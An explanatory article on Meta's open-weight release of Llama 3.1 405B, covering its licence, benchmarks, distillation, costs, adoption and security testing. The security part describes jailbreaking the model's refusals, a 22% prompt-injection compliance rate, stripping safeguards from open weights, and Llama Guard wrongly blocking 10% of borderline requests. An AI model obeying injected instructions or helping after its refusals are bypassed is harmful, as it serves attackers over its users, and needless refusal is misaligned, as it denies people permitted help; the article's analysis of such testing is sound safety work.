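# Joe Spisak and the open release of Llama 3.1 405B

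## What Meta released in July 2024, and what Spisak and Zuckerberg said about it

Llama 3.1 405B is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released it on 23 July 2024 and let anyone who accepted its licence download it. The model consists mostly of 405 billion weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the predictions are good. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and alter it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples they choose. A model whose weights the public can download is called an open-weight model. The best-known rivals at the time, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were closed models, which outsiders could use only through a service, without access to the weights.

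Meta and others had released open weights before, but the claim about quality was new. In its launch post, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), Meta called the 405B "the first frontier-level open source AI model", meaning that it was about as capable as the best models then available. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter the same day titled "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward". Joe Spisak, the product director who led Meta's open-source work on generative AI, explained the decision to release the model openly in talks over the following weeks. The fullest record of what he said is a long podcast interview from two days after the release, Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B and the Democratization of Frontier Models*.

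### The model

Llama 3.1 came in three sizes, 8B, 70B and 405B, named for the number of weights in billions. Each model can take in up to 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Meta measured 3.94 characters per token on English text, so this is about half a million characters, the length of a long novel. Meta had released earlier versions of the two smaller models in April; Spisak called them the "appetizer".

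*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the technical paper by Meta's Llama team, puts the 405B's training text at 15.6 trillion tokens. Roughly half of it was general knowledge and a quarter mathematics and reasoning, with 17% code and 8% text in languages other than English. From these figures anyone can work out the size of the training run. Each token costs about six arithmetic operations per weight: two to make the prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how the weight should change. So the total is

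6 × (405 × 10⁹ weights) × (15.6 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations,

which is the figure Meta gives, and almost 50 times what it spent on the largest Llama 2 model a year earlier.

The Llama team based the model's size on a forecast. It trained many small models on compute budgets of up to 10²² operations, found the best size for each budget, and extended the trend to a budget 3,800 times larger. For that budget, the trend predicted an optimal size of 402 billion weights, trained on 16.55 trillion tokens. Small departures from the optimal size make little difference to performance, so the team settled on 405 billion.

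Meta trained the model on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 processors (GPUs). At the 400 trillion operations per second that each one sustained, training on 16,384 of them would take about 67 days without interruptions. But training was often interrupted, and the paper lists 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs alone. Spisak said "good luck" to people who talk casually of training on 100,000 GPUs. He told Sequoia Capital that Meta took on little research risk and mainly scaled up a familiar design, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3.

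Llama 3.1 405B was free to download but hard to run. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and a standard server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs has only 640 gigabytes of GPU memory. Meta therefore also released a version rounded to 8 bits per weight, which is half the size and fits. Even so, Meta conceded in the launch post that the average developer would find a model of this size hard to use. Spisak described its main role as "a massive teacher for other models", meaning that its outputs can be used to train smaller ones.

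### How it compared with the closed models

Meta's paper compares the 405B with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 16 standard tests. The 405B has the highest listed score of the three on six tests, ties for first on one, and trails at least one rival on nine. A selection of the scores follows.

| Test | What it measures | 405B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following explicit instructions | 88.6 | 85.6 | 88.0 |
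| MMLU-Pro | knowledge across many subjects | 73.3 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| HumanEval | writing short programs | 89.0 | 90.2 | 92.0 |
| MATH | competition mathematics | 73.8 | 76.6 | 71.1 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science questions | 51.1 | 53.6 | 59.4 |
| Nexus | calling outside software tools | 58.7 | 56.1 | 45.7 |

Some of these gaps are too small to be meaningful. The 405B's HumanEval score has a margin of error of 4.8 points either way, which is larger than the gap between its score and Claude's. The eight-point gap on GPQA is harder to dismiss, and the Llama team itself called Claude's lead there significant.

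The team also had people compare answers to about 7,000 prompts, 60% of them hard, without seeing benchmark scores. Annotators rated pairs of answers on a seven-point scale, and a model won a comparison only if its answer was rated "better" or "much better". The 405B matched an older version of GPT-4 and had mixed results against the newer GPT-4o and Claude. On English prompts it matched GPT-4o and beat Claude, but Claude was stronger at coding and reasoning. The team wrote in the paper that the model was "close to matching the state-of-the-art". The launch post went further and said it rivalled the best closed models, but the results support the paper's more careful claim. Spisak's assessment fell between the two. When his hosts remarked that an open model had now caught up with the frontier, he replied "We're almost there", then added that the 405B was definitely in that class.

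Outside judgements on the day agreed, but they were weak independent evidence. In *Introducing Llama 3.1*, the software developer Simon Willison placed the model in the "GPT-4+ class", but he relied on the published benchmarks and had only got the 8B model running himself. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged it "directly in the ballpark" of GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 in *Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's AI strategy, and the new, open frontier model ecosystem*. He thought it was the first open release for which a comparison with closed frontier models seemed fair. Lambert tried the model on Meta's website, where he found its writing good, though it failed some informal tests that most models of the time also failed.

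### The licence

Meta released the model under its own licence, the *Llama 3.1 Community License Agreement* (2024). Anyone may use, copy, modify and redistribute the model worldwide free of charge, and people who modify it own their modifications. Anyone who redistributes the model or builds it into a product must include the agreement and display "Built with Llama". Anyone who sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes their intellectual property loses the licence. Users must also follow an acceptable use policy that bans, among other things, malware, weapons development, military and espionage work, unlicensed legal or medical practice, and passing off the model's output as human writing.

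A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users in June 2024, the calendar month before the release, could not simply click "I Accept". It needed separate permission, which Meta could refuse for any reason. Because only that month counted, a startup that passed the limit later would keep its rights. Fortune (2023) had noted the same threshold in the terms of Llama 2.

Meta did change the rule on outputs in July 2024. The licences for Llama 2 and for April's Llama 3 forbade people to use the models, or any text the models produced, to improve a competing language model. Mitchell (2024) compared the April and July licences in *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* and found that the prohibition was gone. Developers could now use the 405B to write training examples for any model, but if they released that model, its name had to begin with "Llama".

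Spisak told the Sequoia Capital interviewers that the change came after "a big discussion" and "many meetings with Mark". Meta wanted as many people as possible to build on Llama, which meant removing what he called artificial barriers. Researchers had been pressing too, including the Stanford computer scientist Percy Liang, who kept texting to ask when he could have the model. Spisak did not say who at Meta had doubts about the change, or why. He also described bans on using outputs as a long-standing grievance against closed models, which is true, but he did not mention that Meta's own two previous licences had contained such a ban.

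It is unclear how much the new permission changed in practice. Willison welcomed it but said researchers had mostly been ignoring the old rule. For them the change removed a legal worry, and it mattered more to companies with lawyers. In his Interconnects post, Lambert saw a commercial motive in the naming rule because it turned other people's models into advertisements for Llama. He added that most firms building on open models never publish the result, so they would not have to rename anything.

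### Whether this was "open source"

Meta called the release open source throughout. Many people in the software world objected, because the term already had a definition. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains that definition, had made the same complaint about Llama 2 in *Meta's LLaMa license is not Open Source*. An open-source licence may not discriminate against persons or groups, as the 700-million-user clause does, or against fields of endeavour, as the use policy does.

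The Llama 3.1 licence kept both features, and the Open Source Initiative repeated its complaint in a later statement, *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*. The Initiative also objects that Meta excludes people in the European Union, but that exclusion came with later versions. The 3.1 licence does not contain it and names Meta's Irish subsidiary as the contracting party for European users. According to Slashdot's news item *FSF*, the Free Software Foundation, an older campaign group, examined the 3.1 licence specifically and told people in January 2025 not to use it.

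Another objection is that outsiders cannot rebuild the 405B from its weights, as they could rebuild ordinary software from its source code, because Meta published the proportions of its training text but not where the text came from. Lambert called the labelling "open-washing" on release day for this reason. He also thought the licence "closer to freeware than open-source", freeware being software that costs nothing but comes with the owner's restrictions. In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published a definition of open-source AI that requires developers to give details of where their training data came from.

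A Meta spokesperson replied that "there is no single open source AI definition" and that older definitions did not cover the complexities of current models, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). This is a reasonable reply on training data, because people disagree about what the equivalent of source code is for a language model. But it doesn't address the older complaint about the licence, which requires some companies to get permission and bans certain uses. The Open Source Initiative correctly pointed out that these restrictions fail the ordinary definition of open source software, regardless of the data question. Meta seems to have softened its position later. Euronews reported in April 2025, in an article excerpted on the Initiative's *Euro News* page, that the company was calling its Llama 4 models open weight.

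### Spisak, and what survives of his statements

Spisak came to Llama from PyTorch, a free software toolkit that researchers widely use to build and train neural networks. He led product work on it at Meta and helped move it to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit where Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Google and others maintain it together. The AI Conference's biography of him, *Joe Spisak* (2024), also lists product jobs at Google and Amazon. It describes him as an angel investor in and adviser to several companies, including Anthropic, whose closed model Claude was one of the 405B's two main rivals.

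Spisak drew on Meta's experience with PyTorch to argue for Llama. He told Sequoia Capital that outside researchers used to publish new designs as PyTorch code, and that Meta's engineers could adopt the improvements directly because the company used the same toolkit. He expected Llama to bring a similar benefit.

He spoke in public about the release at least four times that summer and autumn, but only the Sequoia interview has a transcript. On 31 July he gave a ten-minute "Overview of Llamas" at a Meta engineering event. The programme, Meta's *AI Infra @Scale 2024* (2024), has no abstract for the talk, and Meta's engineering staff wrote only, in a later post, that he covered the history of Llama and the company's vision for open source AI. The Rundown AI's *Llama 3 Expert Session with Meta's Joe Spisak* (2024) lists timestamps for an online session on 23 August, but not his answers. The timestamps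 show that he took questions on "open vs fully open-source" and on making money, and spent about ten minutes on distillation, the training of small models on a large one's outputs. His autumn talk at The AI Conference has only a title and a promotional summary. Any account of Spisak's reasoning in 2024 therefore relies on the Sequoia interview, a friendly conversation with two venture capitalists who had just called the model "an incredible gift to the ecosystem".

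### The letter beside the interview

Zuckerberg's letter has three parts, on why open source AI is good for developers, for Meta and for the world. He told developers that having the weights would give them control. They could fine-tune a model on their own data, keep that data private, run the model cheaply, and avoid depending on a supplier who might change the terms. He said Meta could afford to give the model away mainly because selling access to models is not its business. In the last part, he argued that open models would spread the power of AI more widely, and he discussed the dangers, distinguishing intentional from unintentional harm.

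Spisak covered much of the same ground two days later. He too said that Meta was not selling a cloud service, but he was more concrete than Zuckerberg about control. He said some companies fine-tune a model on a customer's data and then keep the weights, so the customer has to keep renting a model trained on its own data. He described a founder in that position as "held hostage". He cited the letter twice, once for the hope that Llama would become a standard, and once when his hosts asked whether Meta would always release Llama openly. Spisak answered that Zuckerberg was "pretty committed", but Spisak would not rule out a change. His caution was sensible, since a year later Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source (Nolan, 2025). In August 2026, Zuckerberg again made the case for open source in an essay (covered in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

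Zuckerberg and Spisak both compared AI to Linux, the free operating system that runs most of the world's servers, but they made different points. In his letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Linux had overtaken the closed versions of Unix that once dominated, and that he expected AI to go the same way. Spisak used the comparison to argue that software is safer when many people can inspect it, and that open and closed products can coexist, as Linux and Windows do. He said a future with both kinds of model was "totally fine" with him.

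The comparison with Linux is weaker than either Spisak or Zuckerberg allowed. As Lambert objected in Interconnects, an operating system grows out of thousands of small contributions, whereas a language model needs one organisation to train it centrally at great expense. A programmer who finds a fault in Linux can submit a fix, but someone who finds one in the 405B has to fine-tune a private copy or write to Meta, which decides what goes into the next model. Spisak's other comparison, with PyTorch, has the same weakness, although it holds for the tools and training methods that people build around a model.

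The two accounts differ most on the case against release. Asked for the primary argument inside Meta against open-sourcing the model, Spisak named "competitive concerns": Meta would be handing its technology to rivals. He was not very worried, since the company was moving so fast that rivals would be copying outdated work. He did not mention misuse in that answer, but Meta had considered it. The Llama team's paper describes tests of whether the model helped people plan cyberattacks or chemical and biological attacks, and Spisak talked elsewhere in the interview about safety training and filters.

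Zuckerberg discussed bad actors and China, which Spisak did not address in his interview. Some people wanted American companies to keep their models closed so that China could not get them. Zuckerberg thought this would fail because a model's weights fit on a thumb drive and most technology companies are poorly defended against espionage. He expected that closing the models would leave them in the hands of a few large companies and America's adversaries, while universities and small firms went without.

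## How an open frontier model was meant to help researchers, startups and Meta

Spisak told Sequoia Capital that academia has brilliant people, but that they "don't have a lot of access to compute", so they cannot test whether a promising idea still works in a very large model. He also argued that an open 405B would free startups from dependence on their suppliers, and that Meta would end up with better products.

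### Researchers and the "massive teacher"

Spisak saw distillation as the main research use for the 405B. In the simplest version, someone gives the large model (the teacher) many prompts and discards the bad answers. They then train a small model (the student) to predict the remaining answers token by token, just as it earlier learned to predict human text. The student learns to imitate the teacher on those tasks and costs far less to run.

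People can do this much with a closed model, if its owner's terms allow it. Having the weights makes a richer version possible. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Someone running the teacher on their own machines can record all of those probabilities and train the student to minimise

loss = −Σ p(token) × log q(token),

where p is the teacher's probability, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher gives "Canberra" 90% and "Sydney" 6% as the capital of Australia, the student learns which wrong answer is tempting as well as which answer is right. A service that returns only the word "Canberra" gives the student much less to learn from.

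Spisak said that improving small models with the big one was "how the 8 and 70Bs became the great models that they are". *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* supports a narrower claim, that the Llama team used the 405B to improve the smaller models only in post-training, the later stage in which a model is trained to follow instructions. Most of the 8B's knowledge came from its own pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens of text, or roughly 1,900 tokens per weight, against 39 for the 405B. The team says it deliberately trained the small models far longer than would make the most efficient use of computing power. Later in the interview, Spisak credited the 8B's lead over Llama 2 70B mainly to having about seven times more data.

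In post-training, the 8B and 70B improved significantly at programming when the team trained them on examples from a larger, more capable model. Training the 405B on its own examples did not help and sometimes made it worse. To get around this, the team had the model write programming problems, solutions and tests, then ran the code and returned any errors for it to correct. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and right after correction. The team kept only dialogues that passed every check, which left about a million for training. So examples from a larger model can bring smaller models closer to its level, but going beyond that level requires an independent way to tell good answers from bad ones.

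Outside researchers have used the weights for work that a closed model would not have allowed. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, published *Tulu 3* (2024) to give the public a complete post-training recipe, because the leading companies keep theirs private. The recipe starts with Meta's raw pre-trained models. Researchers train them first on example answers, then on pairs of answers ranked by preference, and finally by rewarding answers that a program can verify, such as solutions to math problems. Each stage changes the weights, so researchers need to have them. The institute also published its data and code, including a set of preference pairs for the 405B.

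Engineers have also used the 405B to study how to run large models. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) examines ways to split the 70B and 405B across many processors, and how each trades speed for one user against total output. It uses Llama because anyone can repeat the experiments. It also calls Llama 3.1 the state of the art among open models. That had stopped being true more than a year earlier, but the well-documented model was evidently still useful for research.

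None of this solves the problem Spisak described. His example was Jamba, an alternative design from AI21 Labs that had good results at a small size. He wanted to know whether the gains would hold at 100 billion weights. Finding out requires training a new model of that size from scratch, and a finished model of a different design is little help with that. The 405B helped people who study, adapt or distil finished models, but people with new architectures still needed the computing power to train them.

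Download counts suggest that most people preferred the smaller models. When the 405B was released, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicted in *Llama Llama-3-405B?* that it would mainly serve to train and evaluate other models, while most people would fine-tune something smaller. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By May 2026, the instruction-following 8B had 152 million downloads, six times as many as the two main versions of the 405B combined.

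Even the 405B's 24.5 million downloads should not be taken literally, because Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files, including automated ones. If each of the 20.6 million downloads of the raw 405B had been a full copy, the site would have sent out about 17 billion gigabytes.

The same list contains a 70B Llama that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its own model, R1.

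### Startups and the cost of running the model

Spisak advised founders not to pre-train their own models. Llama 3 had been very expensive, he said, and Llama 4 would cost even more. If he were a founder, he would "absolutely adopt open source" and hire people who could fine-tune models, connect them to a company's documents and keep them running. He thought a startup's lasting advantage was its data and its contact with users. A startup that had the weights could also distil a small version for phones and send only the harder questions to a large model in the cloud.

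His complaint about services that hold founders "hostage" concerned low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves a model's weights fixed and trains a small add-on. In the 405B, a typical weight matrix has 16,384 rows and 16,384 columns, or 268 million numbers. LoRA adds to it the product of two thin matrices, one 16,384 by 16 and the other 16 by 16,384. Together these have about 524,000 numbers, 0.2% as many as the original matrix. The services keep the small file containing the add-on, which holds everything the model learned from the customer's data.

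An open base model only partly fixes this. If the service hands over the add-on, the customer can attach it to a copy of Llama running anywhere, whereas an add-on for a closed model would be useless because the customer doesn't have the base model. But a company that hosts Llama can still keep the file, so founders need to check the contract or do the fine-tuning themselves.

Zuckerberg also wrote in his letter that developers could run the 405B on their own infrastructure at roughly half the cost of using GPT-4o. He made clear in The Rundown AI's *Exclusive interview with Mark Zuckerberg* that this was Meta's own estimate. Alyssa Vance, whom Mowshowitz quotes, "laughed out loud" at the figure, objecting that it assumed millions of dollars of dedicated hardware, a full-time engineering team and dozens of simultaneous users around the clock.

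The arithmetic mostly bears Vance out. In Meta's 8-bit version, the weights take up 405 of the 640 GB on a standard eight-GPU server, which leaves 235 GB free. The server needs that space to store intermediate results for every conversation in progress. The 405B has 126 layers, and each one stores 2,048 numbers per token of conversation, at two bytes per number:

126 × 2,048 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.52 MB per token.

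A full-length conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore needs 66 GB, so only three fit. About 110 fit at a more ordinary length of 4,000 tokens.

The cost of each token depends on how many of those conversations are active. To generate a token, the server has to read all 405 GB of weights from memory. Eight H100s can together read about 26.8 terabytes a second, so the server can go through the weights at most 66 times a second. Each pass can produce a token for one user, or for each of several dozen users at almost the same cost.

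Suppose the server rents for $25 an hour, or $18,000 a month. With a single user it writes at most 171 million tokens a month, so each million costs $105. GPT-4o cost $15 per million tokens written at the time, according to Interconnects. To halve that price, the server would have to write 2.4 billion tokens a month, or about 930 a second. If each user receives 25 tokens a second, it would need nearly 40 users at all times. With long prompts it could write somewhat fewer tokens and still be half the price, because GPT-4o also charged $5 per million tokens read.

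Vance was therefore right about demand. The figure of millions for hardware applies to a company that buys several servers in case one fails, rather than one that rents a single machine. There was little to dispute about staffing, since Spisak had told founders they would need specialists.

Most startups had a better option than either of these, which was to buy access to the 405B from other companies already hosting it. These hosts charged $3 to $15 per million output tokens, the lowest price being a fifth of GPT-4o's. A startup didn't need its own server, and because every host offered the same model, it could switch if the price rose. This seems to me a stronger argument for open weights than the one in the letter, since it does not depend on the startup having heavy traffic.

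That same competition hurts companies that make models. Spisak said the French startup Mistral, founded by former colleagues of his, was in "a really tough business". It released open models and sold access to them, but hosting companies then offered the same models for less. He thought this was why Mistral had moved to a research-only licence.

Spisak has since joined Reflection AI, a startup that trains its own models, which he had advised founders against doing. SXSW London's speaker page lists him as its vice president of product and head of open source. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, estimates that Reflection spends roughly $150 million a month renting computing power. Reflection's first large open model, Beam, came out in October 2026 and ranked tenth among open models on a widely used index of test results. Spisak's warning about the expense has held up well, but it is still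 unknown whether a startup with billions of dollars in backing can profit from pre-training.

### What Meta expected to gain

Spisak said that even the best models were rapidly becoming commodities, interchangeable goods that compete mainly on price. Anyone with enough data and computing power could get close to the state of the art, he argued, and OpenAI had just released GPT-4o mini at 60 cents per million output tokens. He said the value for Meta lay in its assistant and in the features it could add to Instagram and WhatsApp.

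On this view, giving the model away costs Meta little and may hurt its rivals. Writing in Interconnects, Lambert described the strategy as commoditising the complement. A complement is something people use with a company's main product, as drivers use petrol with cars, and the company benefits when the complement gets cheaper. Meta uses language models inside products that earn money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models.

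Prices in 2026 support only half of the forecast. Models good enough for routine work have become cheap and easy to swap. In *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, 龙 describes companies sending simple tasks to cheap models, often Chinese open ones, and saving expensive models for complex reasoning and critical code. But customers still pay a lot for the best models. Anthropic charged $5 per million output tokens for its small model and $50 for its most capable, which was more than three times the price of GPT-4o in July 2024. If frontier models had become a commodity, competition should have pushed that $50 down towards the cost of running the model.

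Spisak also expected Meta to benefit from outsiders' improvements, as it had with PyTorch. He recalled new model designs and work on detecting hateful memes, for which Meta published a dataset and saw outside results improve from week to week. He hoped outsiders would similarly help adapt Llama to local varieties of a language, such as the French of Canada or Cameroon.

Many outsiders built on Llama. In August 2024, the month after the release, 44% of new fine-tuned and adapted models on Hugging Face had a Meta model as their base, according to Lambert and Brand. It is unclear how much of that work Meta could use. Meta cannot simply merge thousands of altered Llamas into its next model, and competitors can learn from the published methods as easily as Meta can. PyTorch users had years of their own code tying them to the toolkit, but Lambert had warned on release day that a language model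 creates little such lock-in, so developers would move to whichever open model was best.

### Whether developers moved to open models

Zuckerberg had predicted in his letter that the release would be a turning point, and that most developers would then primarily use open models. Developers did move to open models, but within about a year most of them had left Llama. Lambert and Brand show how Llama fared against Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

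| Measure on Hugging Face | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Total downloads, September 2025 | 323.7 million | 325.4 million |
| Total downloads, March 2026 | 476.0 million | 942.1 million |
| Share of new adapted models, February 2026 | 11% | 69% |

These totals are better for comparing models than for counting users. A Meta executive told the NZ Herald in July 2024 that people had downloaded Llama 300 million times, yet Lambert and Brand count only 177 million downloads for all American models by March 2025. They start counting in November 2023, leave out many minor models and filter suspicious spikes from the earlier data, so the two counts clearly used different methods.

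The fall in use was even steeper. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, Meta's share of the text processed by open models peaked at 37.4% in January 2025 and reached zero by August. OpenRouter supplied figures only for the ten busiest open models each month, so zero means that no Llama model made the list. Chinese open models had overtaken American ones in quality in December 2024, when DeepSeek released V3, and Llama 4 did not reverse the trend in April 2025. Lambert and Brand suggest that a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in use, because developers pick the best open model by default.

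The Chinese lead on OpenRouter has lasted. In the week to 22 November 2026, six of the nine busiest models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, against 19 trillion for the three American ones, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). But OpenRouter's figures leave out traffic that goes directly to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so they cannot show whether most developers prefer open models. 龙 cites a more useful figure from the web hosting company Vercel, where open models handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026. That share is large but well below the majority Zuckerberg expected, and Vercel's customers may not be typical.

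Meta returned to the competition in October 2026 with Muse Spark Open. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, judges it well ahead of other American open models but still behind the best Chinese ones. Its licence is more restrictive than Llama 3.1's. Companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate agreement to deploy it in products. The terms also cover the model's outputs, so it is unclear whether developers can safely use them to train other models.

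## Whether open weights help those who defend against attacks

Meta's staff made two security arguments for releasing the 405B openly. Spisak argued that outsiders would find the model's faults and Meta would fix them. Zuckerberg, in his letter, and Meta's security researchers made the broader argument that making capable models widely available helps people defend themselves against attackers. Spisak did not claim this in his interview, where he spoke of outside testing and transparency.

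### Finding faults in the open

Spisak told Sequoia Capital that Meta wanted universities and companies to "red team" its models, which means attacking them to find weaknesses. He also wanted people to jailbreak them, or get them to answer requests they had been trained to refuse. Meta could then train the next version on the attacks that had worked and update the separate filters it supplies with the model. He based his comparison with Linux on this process, since openness lets programmers fix faults sooner.

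Zuckerberg makes the same argument about unintentional harm in his letter. In Platformer's *Meta unleashes its Llama*, the journalist Casey Newton found it sound enough for the models of 2024, which he thought could do little more than repeat their training data. He was less sure it would hold for models that can carry out complex plans.

Mowshowitz reports that a well-known jailbreaker, Pliny the Prompter, got past the 405B's refusals on release day and called it "a piece of cake". But jailbreaking works through an ordinary chat window, so people can do it to closed models too. With the weights, researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations and run as many tests as they can afford without its owner cutting them off.

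Linux is a poor guide to how flaws in a language model are fixed. A security flaw in Linux usually sits in particular lines of code that a programmer can read and rewrite, whereas a model's weights jointly produce each answer. According to CJR's *Meta wants an open AI world* (2024), Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, objected to Wired that outsiders cannot scrutinise a model as they can an operating system. When a model gives a dangerous answer, Meta has to train it on more examples, then check that the problem has gone and that nothing else has got worse. The Llama team found, for instance, that it had to balance reducing harmful answers against avoiding needless refusals of harmless questions.

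A corrected model also helps only if people install it. The same is true of Linux updates, but the person who skips one is usually the one who suffers. Mowshowitz argues that public inspection works for Linux because what is safe for the user is also safe for everyone else. But someone who wants a model's help with fraud has no reason to install the version that refuses.

Spisak's comparison holds for only some faults. If a company's email assistant obeys instructions hidden in a message, an attack known as prompt injection, the company wants that fixed as much as Meta does. But if the fault is that the model helps criminals, the people exploiting it don't want it fixed.

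### The filters Meta supplied

The same division applies to the filters that Meta offered developers. Meta described two of them, both new on release day, in *Expanding our open source large language models responsibly* (2024). Llama Guard 3 is an 8B Llama model that Meta fine-tuned to recognise harmful requests and answers. Prompt Guard is a much smaller model that looks for jailbreaks and injected instructions in incoming text. A third filter, Code Shield, scans the code that a model writes for about 190 known insecure patterns. Meta's security team tested all three, and *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

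| Filter | What it checks | Result in Meta's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | prompts and answers | halved the 405B's compliance with requests for help in cyberattacks |
| Prompt Guard | incoming text | caught 97.5% of jailbreaks and 71.4% of instructions hidden in documents |
| Code Shield | code the model writes | caught 79% of insecure code |

These tools protect developers who install them. The 405B wrote insecure code in 31% of the tests in which it completed a programmer's code, though the researchers had picked prompts likely to produce insecure code. If Code Shield catches 79% of that code, insecure code would get through in about 6% of the tests. Llama Guard has a bigger drawback. It wrongly blocked 10% of borderline requests when it checked both prompts and answers, compared with 2% when it checked only the answers.

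None of this restrains people who run the model themselves without the filters. Wan and colleagues acknowledge this limit when they recommend Llama Guard to "benign" cloud companies that host Llama for others. Those companies matter because few people own a machine that can run the 405B. But anyone who can afford to rent an eight-GPU server can run it with no filter.

### What Meta tested

On misuse, Meta mainly wanted to know whether the 405B gives attackers uplift, meaning better results than they get with ordinary tools such as web search. To test this for hacking, Wan and colleagues recruited 62 Meta employees, half of them experts at breaking into computer systems and half with technical backgrounds but no such expertise. Each participant spent an hour trying to break into a practice machine using a search engine, then an hour on a different machine using a search engine and the 405B.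 Half of each group got the machines in the opposite order, so that any difference in difficulty would cancel out. The researchers divided each attempt into four phases and checked participants' reports against records of what they had typed.

The novices completed 39 of 124 possible phases with the model and 32 without it. That is 22% more, but a difference at least this large would occur about a third of the time even if the model had no effect (p = 0.34). The experts completed 6% fewer phases with the model (p = 0.75). No novice finished all four phases in either hour, although 22 of the 31 said the model had helped them learn faster.

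Wan and colleagues accurately conclude that there was no significant uplift, but they also say that the study could detect only large effects. A study of this size could easily miss a 22% improvement, which would still be useful to an attacker. Participants always used the model in the second of their two hours, when they had already practised, which could exaggerate its benefit. Some may also have been hurrying to get to meetings by then, which could hide it. The practice machines came from the three easiest of the hosting site's ten difficulty levels, so the result may not apply to harder targets.

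Phishing means deceiving someone into giving away secrets or installing harmful software. The phishing test ran 250 simulated conversations for each model tested. The 70B, a smaller model than the 405B, played the victims and graded the attempts, and four people checked a small sample. On a five-point scale of persuasiveness, the people gave the 405B an average of 2.62 and GPT-4 Turbo 2.90. The 70B judged that the 405B succeeded in 14% of its attempts and that the 70B itself succeeded in 24%. Mowshowitz found this odd and suspected that the 70B did better because it was also the grader. Because it also played the victims, its score may reflect how well it persuades itself.

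Wan and colleagues also had the 405B attack a practice machine without human help, in 23 runs of 100 steps each. It was good at identifying the services the machine was running, but every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. The researchers rated the risk as low. However, they gave the model only standard hacking software, with no advanced prompting or further training for the task. They point out that Google researchers had raised models' scores on an earlier version of the benchmark by up to 20 times by adding software that guided the models through the work in steps. Attackers can do that too, so the 23 failures are better evidence of what the model does with little assistance than of what a determined group could get from it.

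Prompt injection was the clearest weakness. The 405B followed the injected instruction in 22% of cases, a rate the researchers considered comparable to those of rival models. The risk falls mainly on people who build products on Llama, who have good reason to use Prompt Guard.

Meta ran a separate study on chemical and biological weapons. Teams of two, some with formal scientific training and some without, had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack. A control group could use only the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 models that could search the web, run code and search hundreds of relevant scientific papers. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, then reconciled their scores to reduce individual bias. Meta found no significant uplift for either kind of weapon and judged that releasing the models carried a low risk.

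The team says it checked in advance that the study would be large enough, but it published neither the number of participating teams nor their scores. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how large an improvement the study might have missed. The study also measured only planning, and building a working weapon takes much more than a good plan.

### Whether Meta tested the right version

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards. Three days after the release, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, argued in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024) that Meta had ignored this. It said that Meta seemed to have tested only the safest version, and that this amounted to "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". Mowshowitz made the same objection. He would count the findings of no uplift only if the testers had used a deliberately unsafe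 version, and even then only in part, because other people would improve the model with tools and fine-tuning.

The charge is wrong about the phishing test. Wan and colleagues used a "helpful-only" 405B, a version without refusal training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. For the hacking study and the autonomous attacks, they used a version they call "unmoderated" but do not define the term. It probably also means a model without refusal training, but it could mean only that participants used the model without a filter. The Center had relied on Meta's main technical paper, while these details are in the security team's separate paper.

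Meta tested the ordinary models for prompt injection and insecure code, with and without filters. That was the right choice because the people at risk are developers using the model as released.

The objection is strongest against the chemical and biological study, where the potential harm is also greatest. Neither the Llama team nor Meta's safety announcement says whether the models in that study would refuse dangerous requests. If they would, participants got less help than someone with an altered copy would get, and the result is too reassuring. Meta did give the teams good tools, which answers part of Mowshowitz's complaint.

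Joshua Saxe, who led Meta's security paper, replied to one critic that his team had shown its work by publishing its tests. This is a good answer for the automated tests, which outsiders can rerun on a modified 405B, but not for the weapons study, which requires human teams and expert graders.

Mowshowitz was more than 99% confident that the 405B was safe enough. He based this on experience with other models of about GPT-4's ability, and thought Meta's tests would probably have missed a danger if there had been one.

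### Attackers and defenders with the same models

Zuckerberg wrote in his letter that when AI is widely deployed, "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors". His example was Meta's social networks, where the company uses AI on a large scale to stop less sophisticated attackers. He reasoned that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions will prevail because they have more computing power to run them. Wan and colleagues made the more modest claim that defenders could use the same abilities as attackers to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems.

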